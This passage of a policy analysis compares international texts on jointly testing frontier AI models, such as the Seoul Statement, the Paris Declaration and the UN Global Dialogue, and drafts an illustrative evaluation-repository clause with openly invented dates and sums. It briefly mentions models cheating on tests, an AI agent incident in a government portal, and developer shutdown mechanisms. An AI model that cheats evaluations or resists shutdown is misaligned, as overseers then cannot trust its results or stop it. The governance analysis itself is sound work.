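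To prevent this, the institutes could run the old and new tests on the same models, including some close to the threshold, before switching. If the new test would move a model across the threshold, the governments would have to either approve that result or adjust the threshold to offset it. The same check would work for a new scoring rule, such as a different way of counting attempts in which a model cheated.

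The Montreal Protocol also separates the roles of experts and politicians. The parties choose the expert panels, the panels report their findings, and the parties vote. For the first assessment, according to UNEP, a working group of the parties combined the panels' reports and drafted the recommendations. Even so, an expert who calls a substitute economically feasible is judging how much cost is acceptable. AI testers make such judgements too, for example when they decide how many false alarms to tolerate. They should disclose these judgements and publish minority views, so that ministers can see which judgements they may want to make themselves.

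Governments can also interfere too much. A ministry that wants to protect a favored domestic company might reject a better test on supposedly technical grounds. The 30-day rule in the table makes this harder, because the change goes ahead unless enough governments object. The main treaty on safety at sea has used this method since the 1970s. Many of its technical amendments take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping.

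The Montreal Protocol's double majority would be harder to copy. An AI version might require a majority of the countries where frontier developers are based and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would mean both of them, so either could block any change. They may not join without that veto, but it is a reason to reserve the double majority for thresholds and leave routine test updates to the institutes.

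If the roadmap is only a political commitment, no voting rule can bind an outvoted government, which could go on using the old test. The signatories could at least require that government to say so within 30 days and name the version it uses, so that other institutes know which of its results they can still compare with their own.

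## Testing the current documents against these requirements

Governments have published several texts on jointly testing frontier models. To show how close each comes to being a roadmap, the table sets out what the signatories promise, who does it, by when, with what money, and how anyone checks. It covers the Seoul Statement, the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and two newer texts. One is Britain and Canada's renewed partnership on AI security, from October 2026, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The other is the co-chairs' summary of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

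| Document | Main promise | Who does it | By when | Money | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement, May 2024 | To make testing methods compatible and develop a network of institutes | All signatories together | No date | None | An intention to "report progress" |
| UN co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | None; it records four areas of agreement | Nobody | No date, though the Dialogue meets again in May 2027 | None, though it calls for investment | None reported |
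| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mostly requests to companies, governments and UN members | Whoever responds | No date | None | None |
| UK-Canada partnership, October 2026 | To work on shared standards, pass on sensitive information and hold regular technical exchanges | The two governments | No date | None | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | A common evaluation framework, a public repository, better incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms | Mostly everyone together; developers alone for shutdown | No date | None | Outside evaluation of models, but no check on the joint work |

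None of the five documents appears to set a date or a budget for any task, but they differ in how much a signatory would have to do to meet its commitments.

### The four shorter texts

The Seoul signatories promised the least. In the text the UK government published, the steps they intend to take "may include" sharing information about models, creating tests jointly and monitoring incidents, so a government that did none of these would not have broken the agreement.

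The Call for Control is bolder, but its signatories mostly ask other people to act. They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. Only a law can make such tests mandatory for every company, and none of the leaders promised to propose one. They also call on governments, including their own, to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore" creating an international institution. A promise to explore something is hard to break, because a single meeting would fulfil it. Britain and Canada use the same verb for staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the Paris signatories use it for a mechanism on incidents.

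The President of Finland's first list of signatories covers 20 countries and the European Commission. That list and the Dutch government's list for Paris together include eight of the Network's ten members. Only Canada is on both, and the United States and South Korea are on neither. So most of the governments that own the testing institutes have endorsed some joint work on frontier models, but in different texts.

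The British-Canadian partnership would be the easiest to turn into a roadmap because it has only two possible owners. Sensitive reports would travel through channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so nobody would have to build a secure system first. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced in 2024 that the two countries' institutes would collaborate. When the governments renewed that partnership, they praised the collaboration but listed no results, so an outsider can't tell what it had produced in two years.

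The UN summary has the widest backing. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement: AI offers benefits if countries build the capacity to use it; large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points are hard to dispute, but none concerns how to test a frontier model.

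The Dialogue's areas of agreement contain no tasks, although Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led its work on safety, wrote that Geneva "handed us the roadmap". Their own suggestions are closer to a roadmap. They want the UN's scientific panel to have a formal channel into the Dialogue before May 2027, which is a task with a date. They also propose a common safety baseline drawn from existing frameworks, and a few trials in which regulators from several countries supervise new AI products together.

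### The Paris Declaration

The Paris text has more content than the others, and companies signed it too. It exists in slightly different versions. The Dutch and French governments' copies list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The difference is in the introduction and changes no commitment, but signatories of a technical agreement would need to know which version they had signed.

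The lists of signatories also differ. The Canadian page lists six governments, ten companies and four research or civil society groups, with a note that the list is still changing. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, and has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian page. President Macron later gave a figure of 18 heads of state and government, so the number of countries seems to have roughly doubled since. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting although his government did not sign.

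**The common framework.** Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse, particularly for cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and would be supported by common standards and test methods that keep pace with the models. This is the right scope, and it includes several kinds of risk that the Network's guidance leaves out. But nobody is assigned to write the framework, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Such limits may never have been the aim. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A framework for methods alone would still be useful, since institutes can compare results even if their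 governments disagree about how to act on them.

**Outside evaluation.** Developers will support evaluation by independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer can probably satisfy this by continuing its current practices. Five governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) accepted this wording seven weeks after they signed the stronger Call for Control in September, which called for mandatory testing with "sufficient access" for evaluators. The most likely reason is that companies also had to sign the Paris text. Under a separate, firmer clause, the signatories will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, backed by independent evaluation. This depends on each country having such standards, and many don't.

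**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is the most concrete promise in the text, because each company is responsible for its own models and an evaluator could run a drill to time how long a running model takes to stop. The commitment doesn't cover models people have already downloaded, and several signatories release or host open weights. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that no international authority could order a shutdown, and that stopping a system spread over many servers is difficult.

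**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories begin by committing to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The scope is good because it covers signs of future harm as well as serious cyber and control incidents. But the text sets no deadline, so it would not have got Australia an earlier warning about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal. It also doesn't require a developer to tell the affected organisation.

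Governments also promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. This commitment is easy to overlook, but readers can easily check a year from now whether each government has one.

### A roadmap proposed in New York

The most ambitious plan for a full roadmap comes from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, with funding from Norway. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN Dialogue to produce a single document with six annexes:

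1. A framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers disclose.
2. A declaration on protecting public information, for example during elections.
3. A framework for access to computing power, data and skills, with a voluntary trust fund.
4. Guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
5. A mechanism for making national rules compatible, with templates for mutual recognition.
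6. A paper on how the many existing AI bodies could fit together.

They argue for the UN because it includes everyone. They count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance, and cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have none of the world's most powerful data centres. A package also gives those countries a reason to care about frontier testing by offering them computing power and training in return. But a quarrel over election rules could hold up work on testing. Governments could avoid this if they were free to adopt the annexes one at a time, as the members of the nuclear reactor forum did with their research arrangements.

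The plan runs for 24 months. Six months of consultation end with agreement on the annexes, a year of expert discussions follows, and governments spend the last six months negotiating the text and sending it to the General Assembly. If the plan had started when the paper was published in January 2026, the first phase would have ended with the Geneva meeting. Camelli and de Mooij wanted that meeting to confirm the six annexes, but the annexes don't appear in any of the reported areas of agreement. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, two months before the second phase would end. Even on the original timetable, there would be no finished text to discuss there.

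The larger problem is that the Dialogue was not designed for negotiations. In June the United Nations (2026) described it as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices. Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format", yet their last phase includes a "negotiating text". Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* does report that one of the first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the process should produce tangible outcomes. But an agreed text would require the General Assembly to open separate negotiations or give the Dialogue a new mandate.

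A body that can't negotiate may still do useful technical work, as the seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. But the seismologists worked together for two decades. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, has no new money from the UN's regular budget, and changes its co-chairs. The General Assembly's president appointed two new ones in October. Camelli and de Mooij propose a small secretariat, which would help with continuity if it had funding.

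They would also have the UN's scientific panel help develop the evaluation framework, define test protocols and recommend benchmarks. The panel can summarise evidence, but it has no mandate to recommend measures and no laboratory for trying out protocols. The passage on the evaluation framework names the panel, national regulators and a UN telecommunications agency as sources of technical work, but omits the Network, whose members run the tests.

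The Dialogue is therefore unlikely to deliver the evaluation annex by itself, but it could review a draft. If the Network wrote one by early 2027, more than 160 countries, including China and the many others outside the Network, could review it at the May meeting. Governments that liked the result could then adopt it without waiting for the other five annexes.

### What became of the Seoul Statement

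The Seoul Statement is the only one of the five texts old enough to have a track record. The Network that its signatories hoped for first met six months after the statement, published its points of consensus 15 months after that, and took another five months to turn them into its first guidance, for a total of 26 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grew 16-fold in the 20 months between the first meeting and the guidance.

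Just before that first meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that the Seoul Statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The table compares CSIS's main recommendations for fixing this with what the Network has done.

| What CSIS recommended in 2024 | What the Network had done by early December 2026 |
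|---|---|
| Publish a statement of goals | A mission statement, November 2024 |
| Set a research agenda | A list of five open questions, February 2026 |
| Develop a common approach to testing | Guidance on automated tests, July 2026; guidance on agents still to come |
| Consider listing the specific risks that members will test for | No list appears to exist |
| Meet about every six months | Meetings in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 |
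| Give members a say in proportion to what they contribute | Britain coordinates through 2026; no voting rule appears to be public |
| Open membership to countries that can contribute | The same ten members as in 2024 |

This is a respectable record for a body without a treaty or, as far as is known, a common budget. Besides the guidance, the members ran three joint testing exercises in the first nine months. They did best at tasks the institutes could finish by themselves. The unfinished items mostly require governments to agree on political questions, such as who decides and who may join.

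CSIS also noted that members were at very different stages. In 2024, Kenya and Australia had not made clear whether they would set up an institute at all. Joining the Network evidently doesn't make a government build one quickly. In May 2026, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* still described Australia's institute as "currently being established", although Australian staff had been running tests for the Network since early 2025.

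The guidance progressed fastest once it had an owner and a date. Britain's institute first promised it for "later this year". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that in April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, narrowed that to July. The guidance appeared in July. This fits the argument for naming owners and dates, but it is one case, and officials may have announced the month only when the draft was nearly ready.

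### Are such declarations worth signing?

Published criticism of these texts concerns funding, permanent institutions, enforcement and vague commitments. Berliner Zeitung found no firm funding behind the Bridgetown text, and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the UN Dialogue in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that commitments need finance and measurable progress. Critics also note the lack of permanent institutions, such as a secretariat that keeps working between summits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris text lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. On vagueness, Camelli and de Mooij warn that global dialogues often produce too many principles and too little follow-through.

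Vagueness is probably the most damaging of these problems. If no one can tell what would count as building a "common framework", no one can penalise a signatory for failing to build it, and a finance ministry can't estimate its cost.

Defenders can reply that declarations create the institutions that later do the work. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit, which also led to the International AI Safety Report. The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement, and the UN's scientific panel came from the Global Digital Compact, which governments agreed in 2024. All these texts would have looked weak if judged by what they required when they were signed.

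The reply is partly persuasive, but it leaves out failures such as the EU-US roadmap of 2022 and the risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before Bletchley, so the summit may have done more to bring it partners and publicity than to create it. When a promise did produce results, a government or an institute was usually already paying people to do the work. On that basis, the Paris evaluation framework has reasonable prospects, because the Network exists and its coordinator signed. The incident-reporting clause has weaker prospects, because no comparable body exists to take it on.

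### Rewriting one promise

The Paris promise on publishing results shows how much drafting is left. The signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository. This "could encompass" test methods, risk assessments and stress-test results. It isn't clear whether "our evaluations" include tests that companies run on their own models, or who decides what is sensitive.

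The version below is an illustration with invented dates and sums. No government has proposed it, and the institutes it names have not agreed to it.

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Open a public repository of frontier model evaluations, including developers' own tests |
| Owner | France's institute, INESIA, runs the repository. Canada's institute is the deputy and keeps a full copy |
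| Format | One record per evaluation: model version, settings, safeguards on or off, test version, scoring rule, number of tries and successes for each task, overall score with its uncertainty, conflicts of interest, and a note of anything withheld, with the reason and a date for reconsidering it |
| Dates | The institutes agree on the format by 31 March 2027 and open the repository by 30 June 2027. From then on, signatories file a record within 30 days of announcing a score |
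| Budget | €600,000 a year for three years: €400,000 for staff, €100,000 for hosting and security, and €100,000 in reserve. Six governments pay €100,000 each, and companies pay nothing |
| Acceptance test | In January 2028 a university team with no ties to the signatories draws 20 records at random. For at least 18, it must be able to identify the exact model and recalculate the overall score. It also checks that every score the signatories announced in the previous quarter has a record |
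| If the test fails | INESIA publishes an explanation within 30 days. After a second failure six months later, the deputy takes over |

The pass mark of 18 out of 20 records is a compromise. A large repository with 5% faulty records will pass about 92% of the time, while one with 30% faulty records will pass only about 4% of the time. Requiring all 20 records to be sound would fail the first repository almost two-thirds of the time.

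The test has a gap, because a developer that dislikes a result could avoid filing it by never announcing it. To close it, signatories would have to register each evaluation before it starts, so that a missing result would be visible. Companies would resist this for unreleased models, because the register would reveal what they were working on. A sealed register that only the two institutes can read might be acceptable.

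Sensitive details also need a rule. Developers could again have ten working days to ask for removals, but the institute would make the final decision. This may be the hardest rule to agree on, because companies now make that decision themselves.

Some governments might have refused to sign a declaration with such detail. The leaders met for one day, partly by video, and could hardly have agreed on a file format. But they could have added a sentence naming an institute to choose the format and setting a date. The governments willing to pay can still adopt the item as an annex, without reopening the declaration. INESIA and the Canadian institute could then start the repository with their own results, and the companies could begin filing theirs once the format had proved workable.
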